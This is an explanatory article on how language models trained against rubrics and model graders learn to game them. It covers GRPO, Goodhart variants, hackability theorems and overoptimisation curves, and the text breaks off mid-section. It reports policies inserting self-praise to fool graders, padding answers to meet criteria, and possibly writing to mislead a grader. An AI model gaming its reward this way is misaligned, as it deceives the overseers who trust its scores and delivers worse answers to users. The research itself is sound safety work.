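# Gaming the rubric: how AI models and their graders adapt to each other in training

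## How rubric-scored training works and where it can go wrong

Rubric-scored training is a way to improve a language model on tasks that have no answer key. A second model, the grader, scores the first model's answers against a rubric, which is a written list of weighted criteria. A training algorithm then adjusts the first model, which researchers call the policy, to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The method is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from a numerical reward instead of from worked examples. The main difficulty is that the people who wrote the rubric wanted good answers, but the reward measures how well an answer fits one particular grader's interpretation of the rubric.

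### Why developers train against rubrics

In mathematics and programming, the reward is easy to compute. A program compares the final number with the known solution, or runs the code against a set of tests. A reply to a parent's question about a feverish child can't be checked this way, because it can be accurate but incomplete, or complete but unsafe. Research reports are even harder to grade. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained a model to search the web and write long answers with citations. They say a short, fixed list of criteria is inadequate because the people who ask for such a report rarely spell out what a good one would contain, and because judging it takes current outside information that a grader may not have in memory. A report can also do well on one quality and badly on another. The qualities named in *Self-Evolving Deep Research via Joint Generation and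 Evaluation* (2026) are factual support, coverage of the evidence, citations, the handling of contradictions, calibrated uncertainty and coherence.

The usual substitute for an answer key used to be a reward model, a network that learns from human choices between pairs of answers and returns one number. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) objected in *Rubrics as Rewards* that reward models tend to pick up on superficial features such as length and formatting, and need large volumes of comparisons. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, trace grading against written criteria to Constitutional AI, a 2022 method that steers a model's feedback with a fixed set of written principles. Benchmark builders were already using question-specific rubrics for evaluation when Gunjal's group, at about the same time as several others, made such rubrics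 the training reward in July 2025.

In one study, researchers had OpenAI models write 7 to 20 criteria per question from a reference answer, then used these rubrics to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on medical and science questions. They compared the results with models trained by a grader that simply rated each answer from 1 to 10. The best rubric variant beat those models by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with rubrics by physicians, and by 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. Part of the HealthBench gain could be skill at satisfying GPT-4o-mini, a cheap OpenAI model that graded the answers both in training and on HealthBench. The gain was much smaller on the multiple-choice test, which has an answer key.

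Gunjal and colleagues worked at Scale AI, a company that sells training data and evaluations. Scale AI researchers also wrote several of the later studies of how rubric-scored training goes wrong, so the evidence is less independent than the number of papers suggests.

### One training step

Each training step starts with a prompt and its rubric. The policy writes several answers to the prompt, with some randomness so that they differ. Together, these answers form the rollout group. Gunjal et al. used sixteen per prompt.

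The grader then reads each answer and decides, for every criterion, whether the answer meets it. Most of the studies here use a plain yes or no, though Shao and colleagues allow half marks. Write $w_k$ for the weight of criterion $k$, and let $g_k$ be 1 if the grader says yes and 0 if it says no. When all the weights are positive, the score is the weight the answer earned divided by the weight available:

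$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k g_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Suppose a parent asks how to look after a child with a fever, and the rubric has three criteria. The answer should list the warning signs that call for a doctor (weight 5), advise giving fluids (weight 3), and explain how to take a temperature (weight 2). Answer A meets the first two and scores (5 + 3)/10 = 0.8. Answer B meets all three and scores 1.0, but it also states the wrong dose for a fever medicine. No criterion covers doses, so the error doesn't lower B's score.

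Many rubrics also give negative weights to faults, and here the formulas differ. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give credit for each fault the answer avoids and divide by the sum of all weights, ignoring their signs:

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

This score always lies between 0 and 1. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, subtract the weight of each fault instead and divide by the positive weights alone, as does *DR Tulu*:

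$$R' = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, g_k}{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k}$$

For example, a rubric might have two merits worth 6 and 4 points and one fault worth −5. An answer with both merits and the fault scores 10/15, or 0.67, under the first formula and 5/10, or 0.5, under the second. A blank answer scores 0.33 under the first formula, because it avoids the fault, and 0 under the second.

That looks like a choice with consequences for what the policy learns. Mostly it isn't, because the next stage only compares answers with each other. The standard algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training on mathematics. It turns each score $R_i$ into an advantage:

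$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

The advantage is the answer's score minus the average score of its rollout group of $G$ answers, divided by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. A positive advantage means the answer scored above its group's average. For any one prompt, the scores from the two formulas for negative weights differ only by a shift and a stretch. Standardising removes both, so the policy receives the same signal from either formula. The choice does matter when averaging raw scores over many prompts. It also matters under Dr. GRPO, a variant that drops the division by the standard deviation, as *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) explains.

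If every answer in the group gets the same score, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt, which is called advantage collapse. Implementations add a small constant to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero in this case, as *OR Else* (2026) and *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) both specify.

Dividing by the spread can make a small difference in scores count as much as a large one. If the group holds only answers A and B, the mean is 0.9, the standard deviation is 0.1, and the advantages are −1 and +1. The advantages would be the same if the scores were 0.89 and 0.91. If fifteen answers score 0.8 like A and one scores 1.0 like B, the higher-scoring answer gets an advantage of about 3.9, and each of the others gets about −0.26. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that groups with little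 variation produce larger advantages. In rubric training, a single answer that happens to earn the last two points is therefore strongly reinforced, regardless of how it earned them.

In the last stage, the update, the algorithm makes the tokens (words or pieces of words) of above-average answers more likely and those of below-average answers less likely. It limits how far a single update can move the probabilities, and a penalty discourages the policy from drifting far from a reference copy. In the basic version of GRPO, every token in an answer gets the same advantage. The calculation doesn't record which sentence earned the points, so when B beats A, the update reinforces all of B, including the wrong dose.

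One such update does little harm. If wrong doses turned up equally often in high-scoring and low-scoring answers, the pushes would roughly cancel over many groups. The harm builds up when errors are more common in high-scoring answers, which can happen simply because longer answers tend to meet more criteria and also contain more claims that can be wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues report a similar pattern, in which their policies gained mostly on completeness and on presence criteria, which an answer meets by including something, while factual correctness, conciseness and relevance declined. They describe the evidence linking these changes as correlational.

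### The two gaps between score and quality

The wrong dose went unpenalized because the rubric left out something that matters, even though the grader applied every criterion correctly. A different failure occurs when the grader misapplies a sound criterion. Suppose a third answer tells the parent only to "keep an eye on the temperature", and the grader ticks the criterion about explaining how to take a temperature. A perfect grader would avoid this mistake but would still give answer B full marks.

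To keep these apart, let $Q$ be intended quality, meaning what the rubric's authors want whether or not they wrote it down, expressed on the same scale as the score. Let $R^*$ be the score that a perfect grader would give under the existing rubric. Then

$$R - Q = (R - R^*) + (R^* - Q)$$

where the first bracket is the grader's error and the second is the rubric's. Nobody can observe $R^*$ or $Q$ directly, but Mahmoud's group found stand-ins for both. To estimate the grader's error, they had a panel of three stronger models from different companies regrade the same answers under the same rubrics. A panel of this sort is a reference grader: it checks the policy and never trains it. To look for errors in the rubric, they asked strong models which answer was better overall, without showing them any rubric.

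Both gaps appeared. When GPT-4o-mini did the grading in training, the policy earned a lot of credit that the panel rejected. A stronger training grader, GPT-OSS-120B, sharply reduced this. Even with the stronger grader, judges without the rubric preferred the model from before training, while judges with the rubric preferred the trained one. In that experiment, a stronger grader did not make up for what the rubric left out.

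When a rubric leaves out a criterion, it can miss an answer's merits as well as its faults. Rezaei and colleagues give the example of a question about how to test for carbon dioxide, with a rubric that rewards mentioning that limewater turns milky. One answer adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide. Another adds a true but irrelevant remark about the solubility of calcium carbonate in acid. Both get full marks, although Rezaei and colleagues regard the first addition as a merit and the second as clutter. The first addition is not strictly correct, because sulphur dioxide also turns limewater milky, which gives some idea of how hard it is to write these criteria well. Rezaei and colleagues also cite earlier work on grader error, in which policies learned to insert self-praise such as "The following advice is the most relevant" and graders often accepted the claim.

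The same paper puts a bound on the damage that omissions can do in a single step. It treats true quality as a weighted sum over explicit criteria, which are in the rubric, and implicit ones, which are not:

$$U = w_E^{\top} f_E + w_I^{\top} f_I$$

Here $f_E$ and $f_I$ are the yes-or-no grades, and $w_E$ and $w_I$ are the weights. Training on the explicit part alone pushes the policy in a somewhat wrong direction. The error is at most the total implicit weight times a factor that depends on how sensitive the policy's probabilities are to its parameters. This bound is a reason to add missing criteria, starting with those that have the most weight. It does not account for grading errors, because the proof uses the same grades for the explicit criteria on both sides of the comparison. It also covers only one update, and errors in the same direction add up over hundreds of updates.

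### Goodhart's law and gaming

In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularised a shorter version in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

A rubric score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the quality the rubric is intended to capture. Among the answers a model gives before training, those that meet more of the criteria are usually better. Training then reinforces high-scoring answers, whether they are better or only exploit an omission in the rubric or a habit of the grader. Gaming means raising the score while the intended quality stalls or falls.

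Most papers call this reward hacking, and some define it more narrowly. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) defines it as learning to cater to the training judge's preferences, and tracks it by having a stronger judge grade the same answers. Mahmoud's group computes an exploitation rate, the weighted share of newly credited criteria that the whole reference panel rejects. Both measures compare graders using the same rubric, so a policy that learned to write answers like B, which earned full marks despite giving a wrong dose, could show no reward hacking on either measure.

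Gaming in this sense is a trend over training, not a single bad answer with a high score, and it doesn't require any intention to deceive. Yang's group describes a policy that learns to open every answer with a tidy bulleted summary, which satisfies the criterion "well-organized" regardless of content. In the group's own runs, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics and tested it on a separate medical benchmark. The training grader's score and the stronger judge's score rose together until about step 240. After that, the stronger judge's score fell while the training grader's kept rising, which is the divergence between proxy and quality.

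### Fixed, revised and jointly trained rubrics

In the fever example, the rubric and the grader stay the same throughout training. This is still the usual arrangement. According to *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026), most methods construct their rubrics separately from the policy's training and then leave them unchanged. A fixed rubric is practical because a score of 0.8 refers to the same list of criteria at step 50 and at step 500. Yang and colleagues argue that it is also a stable target. Once the policy finds an easy way to satisfy a criterion, every later step rewards the shortcut again, and if the criterion is generic and appears in many rubrics, the shortcut is rewarded on many prompts.

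Other developers revise the rubric while training runs. Rezaei's group uses a separate model to compare answers from the current policy with answers from an earlier version, find differences that the rubric doesn't cover, and write new criteria for them. Eight comparisons per prompt yield about eight new criteria after duplicates are removed, and the grader applies the old and new criteria together before the policy updates. *DR Tulu* also shows the rubric writer what the policy found in its web searches, and discards criteria on which all the answers score the same. It describes its rubrics as "co-evolving" with the policy, but the rubric writer is GPT-4.1, which is prompted and not trained. *EvoRS* (2026) notes that methods like these generally revise the criteria but not the procedures for scoring them and combining the scores into a reward.

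The most ambitious arrangement trains the rubric writer or the grader along with the policy. EvoLM, one of the systems that Shan and Shao survey, builds pairs of better and worse answers from the policy's own output. It then improves its rubrics based on how far they lead a frozen judge to score the better answer above the worse one. The policy's answers shape the rubrics, which in turn shape its next answers. This mutual adjustment is called co-adaptation. It also occurs when developers revise a rubric during training, although the rubric writer does not itself learn in that case. Shan and Shao warn that such coupled updates risk feedback loops, drift in the criteria and dependence on the evaluator. Coupled updates also make the score harder to interpret, since it can rise because the policy has improved or because the rubric has become easier to satisfy.

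## Predicting when a rising score stops meaning better answers

Developers who train a model against a rubric want to predict whether, and roughly when, the score will stop tracking answer quality. Most of the theory predates rubric training and concerns economic indicators, small decision problems that a computer can solve exactly, and learned reward models. Each result therefore needs checking before anyone applies it to a rubric and grader.

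### Four ways a score and quality come apart

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that are all called Goodhart's law: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. They often occur together but need different fixes. The paper contains little about fixes, which come from later work or follow from the mechanism itself.

Regressional Goodhart is the effect of noise. Suppose the score $R$ equals intended quality $Q$ plus a random error that averages zero. The top-scoring answers are then mostly good answers that also had lucky grading, so their quality is on average lower than their score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the size of the effect when quality and error are independent and normally distributed. With $\mu$ for average quality, and $\sigma_Q^2$ and $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$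 for the variances of quality and error, the expected quality of an answer that scores $r$ is

$$E[Q \mid R=r] = \mu + (r-\mu)\,\frac{\sigma_Q^2}{\sigma_Q^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2}$$

If the error variance is a third of the quality variance, the fraction is 0.75, and an answer that scores 0.2 above average is on average only 0.15 better. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest variant to beat, because Bayes' rule gives the size of the discount. In rubric training, the discount helps a developer interpret the score but doesn't change what the policy learns, because GRPO standardises the scores, which cancels any constant discount. Averaging several independent gradings does change what the policy learns. Four of them cut the error variance to a quarter and raise the fraction to about 0.92. Four calls to the same grader help less, because averaging them reduces only the random part of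 its errors.

Under these assumptions, expected quality still rises whenever the score rises, but more slowly. Gao and his co-authors point out that this kind of noise can't explain a run in which quality rises and then falls.

In extremal Goodhart, optimisation pushes answers into a range where the old relation between score and quality no longer holds. Among ordinary answers about a feverish child, those that list more warning signs are usually more careful. A policy trained hard on a criterion that rewards warning signs may list forty of them, and the parent can't pick out the three that matter. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish cases where the measure was always a simplification that fitted only ordinary cases from those where the relation itself changes beyond some point. A developer can stop training early or penalise drift to keep the policy close to answers on which somebody has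 compared score and quality. Alternatively, the developer can repeat that comparison on the policy's current answers and revise the rubric accordingly.

Causal Goodhart arises when a criterion rewards something that accompanies quality without producing it. Careful writers cite their sources and get their facts right, because care leads to both. Rewarding citations produces more of them but may not make the writing more careful. A direct test is to add citations to an answer, change nothing else, and ask an expert whether the answer improved. If it didn't, the criterion should reward something closer to the intended quality, such as whether the cited source supports the claim.

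Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with goals of its own. One form is the cobra effect, named after a supposed bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed them. The authority's reward changes what the agents pursue, and they find a way to earn it that the authority had not considered. The same thing happens in rubric training when policies learn to insert self-praise to raise their grades. A policy that models its grader and writes to mislead it would be more worrying. Gao's group left this out of their account because they judged the models of 2022 too weak for it, and warned that their results might not hold once models were capable enough. Averaging more grades doesn't protect against adversarial Goodhart. The developer needs a reference grader that the policy can't easily anticipate.

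*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a forum reply, objects that "adversarial" is too broad a category to be of much use and that Goodhart's original law wasn't about plain noise. The breadth matters in practice because the category covers both a policy that praises itself only because training reinforced self-praise and one that does so to fool the grader. Only the second is likely to adapt to a check it knows about.

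### Why almost any rubric can be gamed in principle

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when improving a proxy could make the true outcome worse at all. Let $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ be the average rewards that a policy $\pi$ earns under two reward functions. The pair is hackable on a set of policies if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

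$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

If no such two policies exist, the pair is unhackable, and no improvement in one reward can ever lower the other.

The fever rubric, for example, gives 5 points for warning signs, 3 for fluids and 2 for temperature advice. Suppose a correct dose is worth a further $v$ points to the parent but isn't in the rubric, and suppose for now that the policy always writes the same answer to this prompt. The smallest gap between two different scores is 1 point, as between fluids alone and temperature advice alone, so the omission can't reverse any ranking if $v$ is 1 or less. If $v$ is 2, an answer with temperature advice and a correct dose is worth 4 points to the parent but scores 2, while an answer with only fluids is worth 3 and scores 3, so the rubric ranks the worse answer higher. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot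 that cleans three equally valuable rooms. Rewarding it for only two of the rooms is safe, but rewarding it for only one isn't, because cleaning the other two is worth more and earns no reward.

Real policies are random, which removes the safe margin. Suppose $v$ is only 0.5, and an update raises the share of answers with temperature advice from 50% to 51% but lowers the share with a correct dose from 100% to 90%. The average score rises by 0.02 points, while the average value to the parent falls by 0.03. Some trade like this exists for any $v$ above zero.

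The paper's main theorem generalises the example. Over the set of all stochastic policies, a non-constant proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does. This is because a policy's average reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, so each reward function has one direction of fastest improvement in the space of those frequencies. If the directions for the proxy and the true reward differ at all, some small change in the frequencies raises one reward and lowers the other.

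Restricting the set of policies to those that are nearly optimal under the proxy, or to those that are nearly deterministic, doesn't avoid the impossibility result. The theorem holds for any set with room to vary in every direction, and Skalse and colleagues show that this includes both of these sets. For a finite set, however, an unhackable proxy that isn't equivalent to the true reward does exist, provided the policies' action frequencies don't all lie on one line. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) added that condition as a correction. The impossibility result therefore doesn't apply to a developer who picks among twenty saved checkpoints, but this guarantees only that some suitable proxy exists, and the developer's own rubric may not be it.

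Language models fall somewhere in between. A network's weights can't produce every possible assignment of probabilities to answers, so the set of policies it can reach may not meet the theorem's condition. For infinite sets of this kind, Skalse and colleagues give one example that allows an unhackable proxy and one that doesn't. Any given rubric is therefore very likely to be hackable for a language model, though this isn't proven. According to *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026), Wang and Huang proved that an agent optimising a finite-dimensional evaluation signal must put too little effort into the aspects of quality that the signal leaves out. A rubric is a finite list of criteria, so this result also suggests that rubrics are hackable.

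None of this shows that training will produce a policy that scores higher on the proxy but lower on the true reward. The definition counts a reversal of any size, however improbable the two policies are, and Skalse and colleagues themselves call it arguably too strict. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls it clearly too restrictive and argues that a usable definition should specify how low the true reward must fall before the result counts as hacking.

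### Overoptimisation curves for learned reward models

Gao and colleagues measured what happens when training optimises against an imperfect proxy. Human judgments were too expensive to collect at the scale they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which the researchers used to train the proxies, smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies from the GPT-3 family against the proxies and tracked how the gold model scored the policies' answers.

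They optimised in two ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the policy itself doesn't change: it writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, the policy's weights change. To put both on one axis, the researchers measured how far the resulting answers had moved from the starting policy $\pi_0$, using the KL divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

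The sum runs over possible answers $y$, and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. For best-of-$n$ the divergence has a formula, $\log n - (n-1)/n$. Let $d$ be the square root of the divergence and $G(d)$ the gain in gold score over the starting policy. The fitted curves are

$$G_{\mathrm{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad G_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive constants with different values for each method. The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ form from data up to $n = 1{,}000$, about 6 nats, and then tested it as an advance prediction up to $n = 60{,}000$, about 10 nats.

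Both peaks follow from setting the slope to zero. For best-of-$n$ the slope is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, so the peak lies at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ with height $\alpha^2/4\beta$, and the gain is back to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning,

$$G_{\mathrm{RL}}'(d) = \alpha - \beta\log d - \beta = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad d^{*} = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad G_{\mathrm{RL}}(d^{*}) = \beta\, d^{*}$$

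and the gain returns to zero at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta}$, which is always $e$ times the peak distance.

With the illustrative values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = 1$, which corresponds to choosing among about six answers, and returns to zero at $d = 2$. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e$, about 2.72, with a gain of 1.36, and returns to zero at about 7.39. This curve is fairly flat near its peak, so the policy keeps at least about 96% of the maximum gain anywhere between $d = 2$ and $d = 3.5$. But the peak's position is sensitive to $\beta$, which appears in an exponent. The peak is at 4.48 if $\beta$ is 0.4 and at 1.95 if $\beta$ is 0.6, which correspond to KL divergences of about 20 and 4 nats.

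In the fits, larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, while $\alpha$ stayed nearly constant for reinforcement learning, so the peak came later and higher with a larger reward model. More training data for the proxy also helped, but no simple formula described the effect, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) still lists that formula as missing. The policy's size hardly affected when the peak came. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence, though the larger one gained less from training.

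Adding a KL penalty to the reward, the usual protection against drift, had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. It didn't improve the best gold score reachable at a given distance, although Gao's group thought this might depend on their settings. They also warn against using $d$ to compare methods, because reinforcement learning moves the model much further than best-of-$n$ does for the same gain. Within one method, $d$ is a reasonable measure of how far optimization has gone. Without a penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the steps.

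Gao and colleagues connect the two constants to variants of Goodhart's law. Noise makes $\alpha$ lower than the slope of the proxy's own score. The $\beta$ term, which bends the curve down, mostly reflects the extremal variant, as answers move away from those the reward model learned from. The constants also give a simple estimate of the benefit of refreshing the proxy. If a developer splits a run of total length $d$ into $k$ equal parts and trains a new reward model for each, the final gain rises by $\beta d \log k$, provided the constants stay the same. With the illustrative constants, a run to $d = 7.39$ gains nothing against a fixed proxy and about 5.1 against four successive proxies. The estimate is surely too generous for large $k$. It implies that cutting the run into smaller pieces always increases the gain, because the curve for reinforcement learning is infinitely steep at the origin,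 which Gao's group admit is unrealistic.

These results are from 2022 and concern learned reward models, so their constants should not be applied to a rubric. The general form has held up in at least one other setting. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences to measure quality and fitted the reinforcement learning curve to methods that have no separate reward model, with half the error of a quadratic fit. In rubric terms, the original experiment measured the grader's error but assumed the rubric was perfect, because Gao and his co-authors had the gold model define quality. They acknowledge that this leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people really want.

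### The angle between proxy and true reward

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) offers a geometric explanation for the peak in the curves. The paper represents each policy as a list of how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. The lists for all possible policies form a solid with flat faces, and its corners are deterministic policies. A reward function is an arrow in the same space, and a policy's average reward is higher the farther the policy lies in the arrow's direction. The distance between two reward functions is the angle between their arrows, after removing the part of each arrow that lies in directions where policies can't differ. An angle of zero means that both reward functions rank all policies the same way.

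A two-dimensional example shows the mechanism. Let $x$ be how much an answer covers and $y$ be how well its facts are checked, with a length limit that forces $x + y \le 1$. The true reward is $x + 2y$, but the proxy is $2x + y$, which overvalues coverage. The directions in which the two rise fastest are about 37 degrees apart. Training starts at the origin and follows the proxy's direction, adding two units of coverage for each unit of checking. The true reward also rises, because the angle is less than 90 degrees. The answer reaches the length limit at (2/3, 1/3), where the proxy is 1.67 and the true reward is 1.33.

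From there the policy can't keep moving in the same direction, but it can still raise the proxy by moving along the limit, trading checking for coverage. It ends at (1, 0), where the proxy is 2 and the true reward has dropped to 1. Neither reward function changed, but once the policy reached the limit, it could no longer improve both qualities together and had to trade one for the other according to how much the proxy rewards each. A harmful turn is less likely when the angle is smaller and more likely when the run is longer, because the policy meets more boundaries.

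Along such a path the proxy rises by less and less per unit of distance, and Karwowski and colleagues built a stopping rule on this. Let $\eta_i$ be the policy's position at step $i$, let $\theta$ be an upper bound on the angle between the proxy $R_1$ and the true reward, and let $\lVert M R_1\rVert$ be the length of the proxy's arrow after the removal just described. Training should stop at the first step where

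$$\frac{J_{R_1}(\pi_{i+1}) - J_{R_1}(\pi_i)}{\lVert \eta_{i+1}-\eta_i \rVert} < \sin(\theta)\,\lVert M R_1 \rVert$$

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.6 × √5, or about 1.34. The slope is 2.24 on the way to the limit and drops to 0.71 along it, so the rule stops the policy at the turn. If $\theta$ is an upper bound, every step before that point improves every true reward within the angle.

The rule is cautious, so it can miss gains in true reward. Suppose the true reward in the example had been $3x + y$, only 8 degrees from the proxy, while the developer still allowed for an angle of up to 37 degrees. Moving along the limit would then have raised the true reward from 2.33 to 3, but the rule would have missed that gain. In Karwowski and colleagues' tests on grid worlds, random decision problems and trees, the rule prevented every drop in true reward but lost on average between 10% and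 44% of the reward, depending on the environment.

The rule is hard to apply to a language model for two reasons. First, the positions $\eta$ have an entry for every possible continuation of every partial answer, which is too many to tabulate, and estimates from samples are noisy. The KL-based distance $d$ is easier to measure but may be a poor replacement. In Gao's runs the proxy score eventually grew roughly in a straight line with $d$, so a test that waits for the slope to fall would have had little to detect. Second, the guarantee doesn't hold if the developer's bound on $\theta$ is too small, and estimating $\theta$ directly requires experts or some other trusted judge to evaluate the true reward. Karwowski's group also derived a method that trains for the worst case within the angle, and *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) similarly trains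 against every proxy that correlates well enough with the true reward. With either method, the developer doesn't have to pick a stopping point but still has to decide how good the proxy is.

### Heavy-tailed errors and bounded scores

A penalty on KL divergence is supposed to keep the policy where the reward is accurate. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that it can fail completely when the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors become rare more slowly than any exponential function. Formally, an error $X$ is heavy-tailed if

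$$\lim_{x\to\infty} e^{tx}\,P(X > x) = \infty \quad\text{for every } t > 0$$

The proof constructs a policy that almost always behaves like the starting policy but, with probability $c/t$, produces an answer whose reward exceeds $t$. These rare answers add at least $c$ to the average reward. If $c = 10$, for example, the reward could exceed 1,000 in 1% of answers or a million in one answer in 100,000. As $t$ grows, these answers become rarer, and if the reward has a heavy tail, the KL divergence shrinks to zero. The average reward can therefore be arbitrarily high while the penalty stays negligible and the true value of the answers is no higher than before training.

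With light-tailed errors this is impossible, since a limited divergence allows only a limited gain. If the errors are also independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, then quality grows without bound as the penalty weakens. Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and mostly found light ones. They also searched for token sequences with extremely high rewards. The best one they found was so improbable that using it in 1% of answers would add about 13 nats of divergence, while raising the average reward by less than 0.03.

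A rubric score can't be heavy-tailed, because it has a maximum. Kwa and colleagues name a bounded reward as one way to prevent the catastrophe. For scores between 0 and 1, a standard result called Pinsker's inequality limits the rise in the average score to $d/\sqrt{2}$, where $d$ is again the square root of the KL divergence. A rise of 0.3 therefore needs a divergence of at least 0.18 nats, and as the divergence approaches zero, so does the largest possible gain. Scores that subtract points for faults have a wider range but are also bounded. Dividing by the rollout group's spread doesn't bring the problem back, since no advantage in a group of sixteen can exceed about 3.9.

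This is weak protection against ordinary gaming, because training runs move much further than 0.18 nats. If the starting policy uses some trick in one answer out of a thousand, a maximum score does not remove the incentive to use it in every answer. That change requires a divergence of $\log 1000$, or 6.9 nats, which is slightly less than the divergence at the peak of the illustrative curve above.

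The theory's reassuring result, that quality keeps growing when errors are light-tailed, doesn't carry over to rubrics either. Quality can't grow without limit on a bounded scale, and errors in rubric scores depend on quality, as the mistakes in long, high-scoring answers show. Kwa and colleagues suspect that this kind of dependence explains why Gao's group saw quality fall even though reward models appear to have light tails. In their example, quality follows a standard normal distribution and the grader's errors average zero at every level of quality. The grader is exact except on middling answers, those within one standard deviation of the average, where its errors have a standard deviation of 2. The highest scores then go almost entirely to middling answers that the grader has overrated. Kwa and colleagues say that the quality of the selected answers approaches the overall average as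 the score threshold rises. It actually approaches one standard deviation above the average, because answers at the upper edge of the middling band need the smallest errors to reach the threshold. In either case, raising the threshold soon stops producing better answers. A bounded rubric has the same problem if overrated middling answers outnumber excellent ones at the top of the scale, and Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, trace over-optimisation to errors among these top-scoring answers.

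Capping the score can also hide harm. The error $R - Q$ is bounded only if intended quality sits on the same 0-to-1 scale as the score, but a dangerous dose of medicine may be thousands of times worse than a missing remark about fluids, and no rubric with ordinary weights reflects that. Kwa and colleagues make the same point about a stock-trading agent, which has no incentive to avoid huge losses if its rewards are clipped. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that whether over-optimising is merely useless or harmful depends on the tail of the discrepancy between goal and measure. For a medical rubric, the worrying tail is in the harm that answers can do, which the score compresses into a few points.

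### Locating the peak

A long training run against a fixed rubric will probably reach a point where quality stops rising and then falls. Gao's group saw this with learned reward models, Yang's group saw it in rubric training, and the geometric account explains why it should be common wherever adding more of one good quality to an answer leaves less room for others. However, Karwowski and colleagues found a drop in only 19.3% of their 30,400 simulated cases. Those were small artificial problems with randomly drawn rewards, so the figure isn't an estimate for language models.

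The shape of the curve can also differ. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal reasoning model trained on a proxy made of surface features raised that proxy from −0.5 to 1.7, while the true reward hovered around zero and never rose to a peak. Skalse and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which the true reward climbed for a long time and then suddenly collapsed, which no smooth curve would have predicted.

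Locating the peak requires an independent measure of quality as well as the training log. The log contains the proxy score and the KL divergence, and the same log is compatible with a $\beta$ of 0.4 or 0.6, which put the peak at 20 nats and 4 nats respectively. If the reinforcement learning curve held exactly, two measurements of quality would be enough. At $d = 1$ the logarithm is zero, so the gain in quality equals $\alpha$. A second measurement, at $d = 2$, then gives $\beta$. With gains of 1.00 and 1.31, the formula puts the peak at $d = 2.7$. But if the second measurement is off by 0.06 in either direction, the predicted peak moves to 2.3 or 3.3, and expert ratings of a few hundred answers can easily be off by that much. A developer who has a measure good enough to forecast the peak can get more out of it by applying it at every checkpoint and watching for quality to start falling.

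## Writing a rubric that is harder to game

The less a rubric leaves out, the longer a policy can train on it before quality falls. Rubrics tend to leave out the same kinds of things, and the most detailed evidence for this comes from a study Mahmoud and colleagues published in May 2026.

### What a policy does with an incomplete rubric

Mahmoud's group trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science prompts. Each prompt had its own rubric from RubricHub, a large collection of machine-written rubrics. In each field, the group trained one policy with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and another with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, keeping all other settings the same. The reference panel was GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The medical run with the strong grader is the most useful here. That grader agreed with the panel on about 92% of criteria,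 so most of what went wrong must come from the rubrics.

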